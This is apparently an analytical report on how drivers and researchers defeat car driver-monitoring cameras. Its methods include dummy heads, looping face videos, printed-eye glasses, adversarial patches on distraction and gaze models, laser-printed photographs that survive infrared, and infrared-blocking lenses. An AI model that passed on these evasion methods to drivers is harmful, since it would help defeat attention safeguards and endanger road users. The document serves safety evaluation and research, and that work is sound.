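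Cars differ in how they respond when the driver-monitoring camera's view is blocked. For *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), engineers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered the camera lens and, separately, obscured the driver's face. Both Ford systems issued alerts immediately. The BMW did not react in either case, though it did detect hands leaving the wheel, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-monitoring camera. None of the 14 systems met every monitoring requirement. The engineers did not try a fake face, so even a car that passed every test might accept one.

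An obstruction rule is also hard to enforce strictly, because many honest drivers would lose assistance if the car withdrew it every time it could not read a face. According to Electrek's summary of Tesla's manual, attention monitoring is unavailable in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat. The next products gave the camera a clear image of an attentive face, which would not trigger such a rule.

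### Model heads and looping videos

In June 2026 several outlets, drawing largely on a report in Wired, described a small trade on Chinese e-commerce sites in plastic heads about the size of a ping-pong ball. A head placed between the cabin camera and the driver hides the driver's face and shows the camera a fake one that always faces the road. Some resemble the actor Dwayne Johnson. Carscoops also lists the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and generic male faces.

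Carscoops and newmobility.news price the heads at $10 to $40, Electrek at $20 to $50 and the Miami Herald at $10 to $50. Carscoops also mentions a Chinese retailer that charges $23. At $50, the most expensive heads cost about a quarter of what the Autopilot Buddy did.

Sellers market the heads as "travel companions" and "dashboard decorations", but according to Electrek, the reviews show that buyers want to look at their phones, eat or nap while the car drives. They want to do more than silence a chime. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, a page of the manual on its Chinese site, describes a warning that a driver can turn off in the settings until the next drive.

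Coverage repeatedly cites a figure of 30 minutes without a warning. Carscoops attributes it to a Model 3 owner who told Wired about a road trip with Autopilot active. Electrek, citing Digital Trends, adds that the driver was eating sunflower seeds with one hand and filming with the other. Neither account describes how well the head worked for the rest of the trip.

These reports seem to go back to one owner, so they may amount to a single confirmation. The details they give, eating seeds and holding a phone, are also weak evidence of inattention, because a person can do both while watching the road. Measuring the head's effect would require knowing how long the driver looked away and how soon the same car would have warned without it. Owners' videos are also biased, because people are more likely to post successes than failures.

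Other products imitate a living face more closely. The Miami Herald mentions photographs, small screens that loop videos of a face moving and blinking, and lenticular images, whose ridged surface shows a different picture from each angle so that the eyes seem to blink. Newmobility.news reports that one screen was claimed to have a "0% error rate" on the Model S, Model X and Cybertruck. It also reports sales to customers in the United States, Canada and South Korea.

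The claim means little without the number of trials. If a device worked in all of $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Even if a seller truthfully reports 20 trials without a failure, the screen's actual failure rate could be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At that rate, a driver who relied on the screen once a day could expect it to fail about once a week.

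### Why the fakes need no optimisation

All the false faces are presentation attacks. Developers train face-detection models to find faces of many shapes in many kinds of light and to calculate where they point, so a driver can exploit this ability without computing an adversarial pattern. A detailed plastic face pointing at the road is within the range the models can detect, and the software is correct to classify it as facing forward. The error occurs only in the next step, when the software treats the plastic head's direction of gaze as the driver's.

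The head's small size is no obstacle either. An object's width in an image depends on its real width divided by its distance from the lens, so a small head nearby can look as large as an adult's head farther away. Software cannot distinguish the two from a single flat image without another cue to distance, such as the shoulders and the seat behind.

It also doesn't matter whose face the head has. According to *Cabin Camera*, another page of Tesla's Chinese manual, the camera performs no facial recognition or other identity check. Teslarati published a list of states that a hacker found in the camera's software, including closed eyes, lowered eyes, a lowered head, looking left or right, phone use and two estimates of what the eyes are doing behind sunglasses. None of the published labels concerns whether the face is real. The list may be incomplete or out of date, but it is consistent with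 reports that a celebrity's head fools the camera.

Each device breaks a different assumption about the link between a signal and the driver.

| Device | What the sensor receives | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the wheel | A steady turning force | Only a hand exerts that force |
| Weight on the driver's seat | Pressure on the cushion | Only a person presses on the seat |
| Lens cover | A dark or blank image | A missing image needs no response |
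| Glasses with printed eyes | The driver's real head with false open eyes | The visible eyes are the driver's own |
| Photograph or model head | A still face pointing at the road | The face in view belongs to the driver |
| Lenticular image | A face that seems to blink | Blinking shows that a face is alive |
| Screen with a looping video | A face that moves and blinks | Natural movement shows that a face is alive |

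The weights resemble presentation attacks on a force sensor, while the lens cover simply blocks the camera. The last two devices are designed for systems with liveness detection, which checks that a face belongs to a living person. If a motionless head does satisfy Tesla's system for half an hour, the software cannot require blinks. The moving faces may then be a precaution against a future update, or only a way to sell more devices.

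The fakes also do not depend on the model's exact parameters. Retraining the face-detection model might well stop an adversarial patch from working, but a convincing fake face would probably still work as well as before.

### Do the tricks work on other cars?

Nearly all the reports of model heads concern Tesla, whose camera differs from those in many other cars, so the heads' success is weak evidence about the typical driver-monitoring system. Tesla's camera sits above the rear-view mirror, while most manufacturers place theirs behind the steering wheel or on the A-pillar, according to Carscoops. An object in front of a camera on the steering column could obstruct the driver's hands or hide the instruments. Tesla's camera is also an ordinary colour sensor, according to Electrek, while many other cars use near-infrared.

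The one controlled result from another make is a 2021 Car and Driver test, in which glasses with printed eyeballs deceived the infrared camera of a Cadillac Escalade with Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped highways. The glasses move with the wearer's head, so unlike a hanging figure they do not depend on where the camera is. The test shows that a presentation attack on an infrared system was possible in at least one production car, but its reliability is unclear because Oliva does not report how many attempts the testers made or how long the deception lasted. Cadillac may also have changed the software since.

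Some Tesla drivers have probably used the heads to avoid warnings for long stretches, since owners' accounts, videos and reviews all suggest it and a simple mechanism would explain it. No controlled test in the coverage shows how often the heads fail, at what speeds they work or whether they still work at night. Nobody has yet shown that the attack meets the standard suggested earlier of nine successes in ten closed-track trials.

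### Electronic devices

A driver could also interfere with the signals behind the sensors, for example by forging the message that reports hands on the wheel. This would not be a presentation attack, because the sensor would still measure correctly. Two news reports show that owners are willing to alter their cars' electronics, but neither describes owners doing so to evade attention monitoring. Electrek reports that Tesla cracked down on more than 100,000 vehicles with unauthorised devices that enable FSD in countries where the authorities have not approved it, but does not say that the devices suppress attention warnings. The Miami Herald mentions owners who reprogram their cars through the diagnostic port to disable automatic engine stop-start.

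### How courts, regulators and Tesla have responded

The best-documented use of a deceptive device on a public road comes from a Chinese criminal case. *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (Evelyn, 2026) reports that a drunk driver surnamed Wang had installed an aftermarket "self-driving cheat", which made the system register a driver in control. Wang switched on the assistance, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car obstructed traffic, and bystanders called the police. The trial court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to one month and fifteen days of detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $560).

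In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, which sets a standard for courts nationwide, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). Under that standard, anyone who activates driver assistance and deliberately evades its monitoring bears full criminal liability, wherever they sit in the car. The court added that other drivers had also installed such devices. Evelyn does not specify what kind of device Wang used, so the case is not evidence for the use of the heads or electronic suppressors in particular. It does confirm that drivers defeat monitoring to sleep, which owners' videos alone could not establish.

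The ruling came four months before the reports about model heads and applies to drivers, whereas NHTSA's 2018 letter was aimed at a seller. The letter's reasoning could also apply to model heads sold in the United States, since their main use is also to disable a safeguard. But a seller of "dashboard decorations" can claim an innocent purpose that the maker of a "nag reduction device" could not. Customer reviews that praise the heads for letting drivers nap would help a regulator rebut that claim.

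Tesla had not commented publicly on the heads by 20 June 2026, according to the Miami Herald. A week later, a new version of its phone app contained code for an identity check. According to Electrek, the cabin camera would have to match the driver to an authorised profile before FSD could start. The code was not a working feature. Electrek attributes it to Tesla's commercial interest in tying FSD, which it sells by subscription, to the account holder.

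Such a check would stop a footballer's head from activating the system. It would be less effective against an owner who showed their own face at the start and then put the head in place, unless the car repeated the comparison during the drive. Even then, the owner could try a photograph or video of themselves.

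## What have laboratory attacks on driver-monitoring models shown?

Researchers have mostly studied attacks that use computed changes to an image or signal to cause a driver-monitoring model to make errors. Showing the camera a dummy head is a different kind of attack, which succeeds even though the face-detection software works correctly. The experiments with computed changes used stored images and recorded signals, and accuracy often fell sharply. No published experiment appears to have tested a computed pattern on a driver-monitoring system in a car.

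### A patch for the distracted driver

In 2024 Kumar and colleagues published BB-Patch, a method that a driver could use by sticking a printed pattern on a dash camera. They tested it on the AUC Distracted Driver dataset, which contains colour images of 44 drivers, taken from the side by a camera above the front passenger seat. The models had to classify each image as safe or unsafe driving.

A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel of a patch affects the output, but BB-Patch has to estimate this from outputs alone. The program makes a small random change to the patch, runs the model again and measures how the model's error has changed. If the error grew, the program moves the patch further in that direction; if it shrank, the program moves the patch the opposite way. This technique is called zeroth-order optimisation, and in its standard form the estimated slope is

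$$g=\frac{d}{\mu}\,\bigl[F(P+\mu u)-F(P)\bigr]\,u$$

where $P$ is the patch, $u$ a random direction of length one, $\mu$ the size of the change, $d$ the number of pixel values in the patch and $F$ the model's error. One random direction reveals little about thousands of pixel values, so the program also averages each estimate with those from earlier steps.

The error $F$ is an average over many images, with the patch shifted, rotated and resized. Without this averaging, the search could produce a pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly aligned. A driver cannot place a sticker that precisely, and the camera shakes. The averaged patch is usually weaker than the best patch for any single position, but it works in more positions.

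Kumar and colleagues compared their patch with the Universal Patch, an older design that they computed with full access to the models.

| Model | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with the Universal Patch | Accuracy with BB-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.63% | 65.70% | 51.20% |
| XceptionNet | 95.97% | 56.70% | 55.30% |
| MobileNet | 96.77% | 66.00% | 62.80% |
| VGG16 | 98.10% | 60.50% | 75.30% |
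| ConvNet | 97.29% | 89.50% | 82.10% |

BB-Patch lowered the accuracy of four of the five models more than the white-box patch did. This is surprising because an attacker with exact gradients should do at least as well as one who estimates them, so the white-box patch may have been poorly tuned. The study also lacks a comparison with a plain sticker of the same size, which would lower accuracy too if it covered the driver's hands or phone.

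Kumar and colleagues describe printing the patch, but they report testing it only in stored images, where software pasted it in. The pasted pattern stayed sharp, but a real sticker on a lens would be too close to the camera to be in focus, so its pattern would blur and lose most of its computed detail.

A driver could not run the search on the car either. If the search took 10,000 queries, the driver would spend nearly ten hours looking away from the road, because under the European timer a car warns only after at least 3.5 seconds of looking down. The realistic method is a transfer attack, computed at home on a substitute model. Kumar and colleagues give cross-model results only for general image collections. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, a patch computed on ResNet50 cut VGG16's accuracy from 64.06% to 34.22%.

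### Why accuracy is the wrong measure for an evasion

The driver needs to know how often a distracted driver passes as safe. Accuracy mixes that with the opposite error, in which the model classifies an attentive driver as distracted. If $\pi$ is the share of test images that show distraction, $m$ the share of those that pass as safe and $a$ the share of safe images that the model calls unsafe, then

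$$1-\text{accuracy}=\pi m+(1-\pi)a$$

ResNet50's accuracy of 51.20% means an error rate of 48.8%. If half the images show distraction, $m$ could be anywhere from 0 to 97.6%. A value of 97.6% would make the patch an almost perfect evasion, while a value of 0 would mean it only caused false alarms, and the driver would remove it within minutes. If 80% of the images show distraction, the range narrows to between 36% and 61%. For VGG16, an even split would put $m$ between 0 and 49.4%.

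Kumar and colleagues report neither $m$ nor $a$. They state that the patch makes the model predict safe driving, but their procedure optimises the patch until the model classifies images incorrectly. With two classes, classifying safe driving as unsafe counts as success just as much as the reverse. An evasion attack would need a search that counts only unsafe driving classified as safe.

### Moving the estimated gaze

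A patch could also distort the system's estimate of where the driver is looking. In *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked models that estimate gaze direction from ordinary webcam images. They had white-box access, and none of the images came from cars. They measured success by the angle between the model's estimate and a direction they had chosen in advance, so a smaller angle means a stronger attack.

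Xu and colleagues computed a circular patch and placed it at a fixed spot on the face, away from the eyes and other landmarks so that software could still detect the face. The target directions were 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees to one side, and the estimate ended up an average of 10.13 degrees from the target. The patch was digital, and the researchers doubted that a printed one would work as well, partly because printed colours differ from screen colours. When they made the pattern smoother, the average distance from the target grew to 18.03 degrees, and with stronger smoothing it grew to 38.35 degrees.

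An average error of 10 degrees may be small enough for an attack to cause a false alarm. If the attacker's target is a gaze 45 degrees down, an estimate that misses by 10 degrees is still at least 35 degrees down, inside the European warning zone that begins at 30. But the error varies between images, and the estimate would have to stay in the zone for at least 3.5 seconds. Evasion requires less precision, because any estimate outside the warning zone is enough. Xu and colleagues did not test a straight-ahead target, the obvious choice for hiding a driver's phone use.

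The patch was computed on a tenth of one person's images and tested on all the images of that person. This setup fits an owner-approved attack, since drivers can photograph their own faces as often as they like. It provides little evidence that a patterned gift would work on a stranger.

Xu and colleagues also altered pixels across the whole image, a stronger attack that requires access to the data. Three of the four model designs then produced almost any gaze direction the attacker chose, with average errors between 0.6 and 3.2 degrees. The fourth, CA-Net, which combines the full face with both eyes, missed the target by about 37 degrees. Xu and colleagues call CA-Net robust, but they attacked its face and eye inputs separately, which may have weakened the attack. They also did not report how far its estimates were from the person's true gaze, which matters because an estimate that misses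 the attacker's target can still be wrong enough to prevent a warning.

The attack's success also depended on which part of the face it changed. On one model, changing only the nose left the gaze estimate about 30 degrees from the target, changing only the eyes brought it within 0.3 degrees, and changing the face outside the eyes, nose and mouth brought it within about 1 degree. A pattern on the cheeks or forehead could therefore, in principle, influence a gaze model without covering the eyes. *SecureGaze* (2025) tested a simpler object, a piece of white tape worn by participants, but only on a model in which the attacker had already planted a backdoor.

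### Closed eyes in still images

In *Robust SleepNets*, Alparslan and Kim (2021) trained two drowsiness-detection models to classify eyes as open or closed, one on tiny grey images of single eyes and the other on photographs of whole faces. The researchers then altered the images with three standard white-box methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps within a fixed limit, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the classification.

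They also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. The table gives accuracy for the models trained without artificially varied images.

| Attack | Eye model | Eye model after adversarial training | Face model | Face model after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – | 90% | – |
| PGD | 81.70% | 81.70% | 79.18% | 81.03% |
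| FGSM | 52.18% | 54.47% | 49.28% | 49.28% |
| DeepFool | 55.69% | 55.09% | 62.47% | 52.58% |

Adversarial training barely helped, and against DeepFool it made the face model worse. The settings may partly explain these results. PGD is essentially repeated FGSM and is normally the stronger attack, so its weak result here is suspicious. Alparslan and Kim attribute the weak result to the small area the eyes occupy.

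Alparslan and Kim's other scores illustrate why accuracy is a poor measure of evasion. Under FGSM, one adversarially trained eye model had an accuracy of 51.14%, a precision of 26% and a recall of 51%. These match the scores of a model that puts every image into one class containing 51.14% of the test set, since its weighted precision would be $0.5114^2\approx0.26$. Such a model would pass every sleeping driver as awake if that class were "open", and sound the alarm for every driver if it were "closed". Alparslan and Kim do not state which class it was.

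They also leave out the timer that measures how long the eyes stay closed. They treat drowsiness as eye closure that lasts longer than some threshold, and explicitly do not address how to choose that threshold.

In a later study on the same two image collections, *Driver Drowsiness Detection Using Swin Transformer and Diffusion Models*, Abd El-Nabi, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report much better defences. They cleaned each image with a model that removes noise, then classified it with an adversarially trained network. They report significant gains in resilience and an accuracy of up to 99.82%, but that figure is the best across clean and noisy conditions, so it is not the accuracy under attack. The main tests again used still images, with only preliminary trials on video.

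### Drowsiness in the heartbeat

Some drowsiness detectors don't use a camera. In *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Vitorino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) trained models on variations in the time between heartbeats, recorded from 14 people at three stages of sleep deprivation. Each sample covered 60 to 210 seconds.

The attack by Vitorino and colleagues tried only to turn "drowsy" into "awake", which is the right goal for an evasion attack. The attacker could see the predicted class but not the model's parameters or training data. The attack altered the heartbeat statistics within plausible limits, stopping after 30 rounds or once the model classified every drowsy sample as awake. The researchers measured the effect with the F1 score, which is high only if a model detects most drowsy samples and raises few false alarms. All six models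 scored above 75% before the attack, with a best score of 81.58%, but only one stayed above 60% afterward.

Adversarial training worked much better than it had for Alparslan and Kim. One model kept its score of 79.19% throughout the attack. Another scored 83.33% on ordinary data, higher than any model without adversarial training, and fell to 72.62% under attack.

These scores probably overstate how well the models detect drowsiness. Consecutive samples overlapped by half, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so some test samples shared half their heartbeats with a training sample from the same person. Each session also had a single label, so a model could score well by recognising the session instead of the drowsiness. A fairer test would use people who were not in the training data.

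The attack also has no obvious physical form. A printed pattern would not work, because a driver would have to forge the sensor's signal or change the computed statistics inside the system.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not filled the gap left by BB-Patch, although face-recognition researchers have shown that people can wear computed patches. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a patch built up from soft-edged blobs. At each step, the program keeps the addition that most reduces the similarity between the wearer's face and their stored identity, using only the scores from a substitute model. The researchers printed the patch, wore it and filmed the result. In most of the example frames, the system rated unrelated faces as more similar to the wearer than the wearer's own reference photograph. This makes a printed attack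 on a driver's face more plausible, but it is not direct evidence, because a distraction warning doesn't depend on who the driver is.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test inside a car, but it involved no attacker. It looked for ordinary cabin scenes that cause errors in vision-language models, which use words to answer questions about images. The systems tested included two BMW prototypes. A program rendered artificial scenes with different drivers, lighting, luggage, phones and child seats, then kept those that produced the most errors and varied or recombined them, much as BB-Patch varies a pattern.

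A scene counted as a failure if the model got at least one feature wrong. For the two BMW prototypes, the search produced failures in 66.5% and 61.7% of scenes, compared with 37.2% and 30.0% of random scenes. Few of these errors would help a distracted driver. The prototypes' most common mistakes were about the direction of a baby seat, then about luggage.

The researchers then rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car, with real people and a doll for the baby. In 89% of comparisons, one prototype was either right about a feature in both the simulated and real scenes or wrong about it in both. This figure includes the features it got right both times, so it is not the share of failures that recurred in the real car. The system often misjudged scenes with a belted driver in a black shirt, for example. The method could help an attacker with a similar simulator search for clothing or objects that cause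 errors without looking suspicious.

Vision-language models may not be the main target of attacks in future cars. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu et al., 2026) argues that large ones are too slow for continuous monitoring and uses a compact model instead, with the larger one as an optional check. *DSBench* (2025) says that driving research on vision-language models still concentrates on the view outside the car.

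### How far the laboratory is from a production car

The side-view images in BB-Patch show the driver's arms, hands and phone, whereas a camera on the steering column captures mostly the face. The attacked models also classified a whole image at once, but many production systems calculate eyelid positions and head pose before they estimate attention. A patch that changes a whole-image classifier's output from "unsafe" to "safe" does not necessarily change the eyelid positions these systems calculate.

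*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) explains that printing and re-photographing a patch can also weaken it by changing its colour and brightness and limiting its resolution. Monochrome cameras that use near-infrared light, such as the one in *Development of Low-Cost Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System using Eye Centre Tracking* (2026), would lose even more of the patch's colour.

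The effect of a timer depends on its design. Suppose that a system alerts only after 20 consecutive frames above its threshold, and that a patch makes the model misread a quarter of the frames, at random. The chance that at least one frame breaks the run is

$$1-0.75^{20}\approx0.997$$

so a mediocre patch would suppress nearly every alert that depended on a single run. An induced alarm would need 20 misread frames in a row, which at this rate would practically never happen. A system that measures the share of closed-eye frames over a minute would hardly be affected, because a sleeping driver would register 75% closure instead of 100%. Real frames are not independent, however. Consecutive images look almost the same, so a patch that fails in one will often fail for a whole second.

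Production systems may also use signals that a patch cannot alter. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, many vehicles detect fatigue mainly from steering, often together with journey time and time of day. *Comprehensive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning Systems* (2026) describes a camera system that adapts its eyelid threshold to the individual driver, and its evaluation also considers driving time and speed. A driver who deceives the camera in such a car might still get a fatigue warning.

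The data also differ. Celona et al. (2026) note that developers often train driver-monitoring models on recordings from laboratories, simulators or a single vehicle with a fixed camera. *PQ-DAF* (2025) still uses the AUC dataset alongside State Farm, a similar collection with 17,462 images of only 26 people. *C-DIRA* (2025) warns that State Farm has no driver labels, so the same person may appear in both training and test images. A model can then score highly by relying on familiar people and backgrounds, and a small disturbance may cause more errors than it would in a model trained on varied drivers. Even without an attack, a specially trained model reached only 84.58% accuracy for fatigue and 81.06% for distraction on the more recent *InCarEmo* recordings. An experiment on such data would have to separate the errors caused by a patch from those the model makes anyway.

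Carmakers do not publish their models, so an attacker has to compute the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the car's, which works best when the two are similar. In the thesis *SRED*, on emotion detection for driver assistance, attacks computed on one model cut another's accuracy from 74.11% to 7.77%, one of the largest drops reported. However, the two models had been trained similarly, and the attacker altered the pixels directly. A driver can check how closely a substitute resembles the car's model only by trying the finished patch in the car.

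None of this shows that production systems resist computed patches. A closed model may be easier to fool than the academic ones, and its owner may never have tested it against such an attack.

### Why compute a patch when a model head costs $10?

Most drivers have no reason to use an adversarial patch, because a dummy head requires no substitute model, training images or printing trials. A seller could spread the cost of computing a patch over many customers, but a software update might stop the patch from working before the seller had recovered that cost.

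A patch would be more practical than a plastic head in some situations. It would not block the view of the instruments when the camera is on the steering column. It would also leave the driver's face visible, which could satisfy an identity check during the drive. A lorry driver whose employer reviews video clips might also prefer a patterned cap, because a manager would recognise a plastic head at once.

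Glasses with printed eyes, like those that worked against the Cadillac, already offer some of these advantages because they leave most of the face uncovered. Attackers would have more reason to use a computed pattern if cars could reject printed eyes, photographs and looping videos. The pattern would then have to make the attention model misjudge the driver without causing the liveness check to flag the face as fake.

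## Does infrared sensing make a cabin camera harder to deceive?

Infrared sensing defeats many cheap fakes, including ordinary phone screens and most inkjet prints, because they look dark or blank to an infrared camera. Fakes made from suitable materials can still work. Researchers have fooled near-infrared face recognition with laser-printed photographs, printed glasses and an ink that people can barely see. Those experiments attacked systems that identify people, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that measure attention.

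### How a near-infrared image forms

Silicon image sensors respond to wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres, well beyond the roughly 700 that people can see. Colour cameras usually have a filter that blocks infrared, which would otherwise distort their colours. Li and colleagues explain that replacing this filter with a band-pass filter, which admits only a narrow range of wavelengths, turns the camera into a near-infrared one. In a cabin camera, that range has to match the wavelength of the camera's own lamps, usually 850 or 940 nanometres.

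The lamps emit very short, intense flashes in time with the shutter, according to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), a study of in-cabin image recognition. To a first approximation, the brightness of a point in the image is

$$I=k\,(E_c+E_a)\,\rho$$

where $E_c$ is the light from the camera's lamps, $E_a$ is infrared from other sources such as the sun, $\rho$ is the share of it that the surface reflects, and $k$ depends on the lens and sensor. The surface's visible colour does not enter the formula. If two neighbouring areas of a print receive the same light, the contrast between them is

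$$C=\frac{|\rho_1-\rho_2|}{\rho_1+\rho_2}$$

Suppose the black and white areas of a patterned cap reflect 10% and 80% of visible light. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 0.78. If the black dye absorbs little infrared, the same areas might reflect 70% and 80% of it, which reduces the contrast to 0.07. Brighter lamps would not restore the pattern, because they increase the difference and the sum in the same proportion. An adversarial patch computed for a colour camera consists of such contrasts, so it can almost vanish in infrared while looking unchanged to the person wearing it.

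### Photographs and screens

A phone screen emits visible light, which the camera's band-pass filter blocks. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) pointed an 850-nanometre camera at a lit display and got a completely black image. Most inkjet prints also fail to deceive the camera, because it records little of the ink.

In *The Invisible Threat*, George and Marcel (2025) measured how much protection this gives. They tested three face-recognition systems, one of them commercial, on recordings of masks, printed photographs and tablet videos that imitated enrolled people. They set each system to accept about one stranger in a thousand.

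| Type of fake | Accepted in visible light | Accepted in near-infrared |
|---|---|---|
| All fakes together | 80–86% | 16–32% |
| Masks | 50–67% | 15–59% |
| Laser-printed photographs | 100% | 97–100% |

The combined figure makes infrared look safer than it is, because an attacker can choose the type of fake. Laser-printed photographs worked almost every time and are easy to make.

In infrared, a commercial fake detector caught every tablet video and every print that was not laser-printed, but it missed 98.2% of the laser-printed photographs. It also rejected 29.8% of real faces. The detector that Kotwal and colleagues tested on in-car infrared recordings did far better, so the failure may be specific to the commercial product.

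Screens can also be adapted to emit infrared. Hu and colleagues built one from parts costing less than $400. They had to add different polarising films as well as an infrared backlight, because the films that normally control each pixel's brightness don't work properly at infrared wavelengths. They then played infrared videos of 22 volunteers to laptop login cameras from HP, Dell and Lenovo. All 20 attempts per volunteer on each camera succeeded.

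A still photograph shown on the same display failed, which suggests that the login software checks for movement. The attack also failed when the researchers switched on an optional check that uses the laptop's colour camera as well. Microsoft released a patch in April 2025.

A thief trying to fool a car's face lock would need infrared footage of the owner. Hu and colleagues generated such footage from ordinary video, with a success rate of 97.93%, but they needed at least one matched pair of visible and infrared images of the victim. Drivers who want to evade attention monitoring can film themselves in infrared.

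### Infrared lights hidden in a cap

In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) mounted small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap to light the wearer's face. They targeted an ordinary colour camera that let some infrared through and recorded it as faint purple spots, not an infrared camera of the kind used in cabins.

In the simpler attack, the lamps flooded the face with light. The wearer turned their head in front of the camera for five seconds, and the software found no face in any frame. The second attack was meant to make FaceNet, a face-recognition model, identify the wearer as a particular victim. FaceNet converts each face into a list of numbers and treats two faces as the same person if the distance between their lists is below 1.242. A program with full access to the model calculated the position, size and brightness of the spots of light.

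The headline success rate of over 70% refers to these calculations on stored photographs. It also applies only to victims whose faces were already fairly close to the attacker's:

| Distance between attacker and victim before the attack | Share of victims for whom the program found a solution |
|---|---|
| 1.242–1.40 | 73–76% |
| 1.40–1.55 | 47–48% |
| 1.55–1.70 | 14–19% |

On average, the computed spots reduced the distance by about 0.23. With that reduction, a pair starting at 1.40 would drop to 1.17 and pass, while one starting at 1.60 would drop to 1.37 and fail. In the physical test, one wearer tried to imitate four victims from the closest group and succeeded each time, but had up to ten minutes per victim to adjust the lamps while a computer showed the remaining distance.

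A near-infrared cabin camera would be harder for this cap to deceive. A filter that passes light around 940 nanometres would block most of the output of the cap's 850-nanometre lamps. Even 940-nanometre lamps would have to compete with the camera's flash. If the shutter is open for 1 millisecond in every 50 and the flash fires only then, a steady lamp with the same average power would contribute only a fiftieth as much light to the image.

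The cap is also unsuitable for a long drive. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the light on the wearer's skin was about 50% stronger than sunlight, and they took a five-minute break after each minute of exposure.

### Glasses and ink designed for infrared

An attacker can also compute a pattern for infrared from the start. Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, first printed a scale of greys from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and photographed it in infrared. The greys came out between about 40 and 180, so the program that designed the pattern added a penalty for every pixel value $x_{ij}$ outside that range:

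$$\mathrm{NPS}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\bigl[\max(0,\,40-x_{ij})+\max(0,\,x_{ij}-180)\bigr]$$

The program also favoured smooth patterns and averaged over small shifts of the glasses and movements of the head. The researchers printed the patterns and attached them to glasses frames that covered 8% of the face image.

Three people wore the glasses in a dark room, and the researchers tested six face-recognition models on ten images per person for each attack. The models misidentified the wearer in 98.33% of images when any wrong identity counted, and in 77.77% when the wearer had to pass as a specific person. For the one model with adversarial training, the rates were 96.66% and 36.66%.

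These are white-box results. When Cohen and Sharif tested glasses computed for one model on another, the success rate for causing any misidentification ranged from 0% to 63%, and was at most 13% against ResNeSt, the model whose design differed most from the others. The lower figures are a better guide to what a driver could expect from a pattern computed at home.

*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes a black-box attack using ink that absorbs infrared but is hard for people to see. A program set the shapes and positions of several ink patches on the face, avoiding the eyes and mouth, using only the labels and scores the target model returned. The physical test used about 350 video frames in which the wearer's head turned by up to 30 degrees.

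| Method | Frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ink with computed shapes and positions | 82.46% |
| Printed glasses | 64.18% |
| Ink placed at random | 45.84% |

The random patches are a control that the BB-Patch experiment lacked. They achieved more than half the success rate of the computed patches. Much of the effect therefore came from simply having dark marks on the face. The effective sample is smaller than the number of video frames because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The test used only 850-nanometre light, and the ink might absorb less at the 940 nanometres that newer cabin cameras use.

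Few papers study attacks in the near-infrared band. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* covers 40 papers and lists only one that used a near-infrared face dataset. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) attacks software that detects whole people rather than faces.

### What carries over to attention monitoring

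The findings about materials apply to any camera that uses the same wavelengths. A tablet video that appears black on a login camera will also appear black on a driver-monitoring camera, and a laser-printed face should be visible on both. Consistent with this, glasses with printed eyes deceived an infrared Cadillac system in 2021, but a still print would fail if the system required blinks.

The computed patterns' success rates against face recognition don't apply to driver monitoring, because a model can mistake one person for another while the monitoring software still measures the gap between the eyelids correctly. The ink patches left the eyes uncovered, and the experiment did not measure whether they changed the estimated gaze or eyelid position. The patches are more likely to affect a model that estimates gaze from the whole face. Xu and colleagues shifted such estimates by changing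 pixels away from the eyes, though only in digital colour images. An attacker would have to compute a new pattern to target gaze or eye closure.

The light from the cap also stopped the software from finding facial landmarks, which many monitoring systems need too. But a system that cannot find a face should issue an obstruction notice rather than treat the driver as attentive.

Infrared sensing also allows a form of evasion that colour cameras do not. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing* notes that ordinary spectacle lenses let most near-infrared through, but lenses with an infrared-blocking coating hide the eyes and can cause "silent failure" in software that relies on the pupils. Such lenses can look clear to a passenger or an employer. If the system then fell back on head pose, it would miss "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move but the head stays still. This evasion requires no computed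 pattern, but it works only if the car does not report that it has lost sight of the eyes.

### Light from outside the car

An attacker outside the car could try shining infrared light through a window, but imitating closed eyes or a lowered gaze would require placing the light precisely on the driver's face, which is difficult from a distance. A lamp that makes a spot 3 centimetres wide from 10 centimetres away makes one 3 metres wide from 10 metres, at one ten-thousandth of the intensity. A focused beam would stay intense, but to stay within a 3-centimetre area from 10 metres away, its aim could vary by only about 0.17 degrees in total. The driver's head and the car both move more than that.

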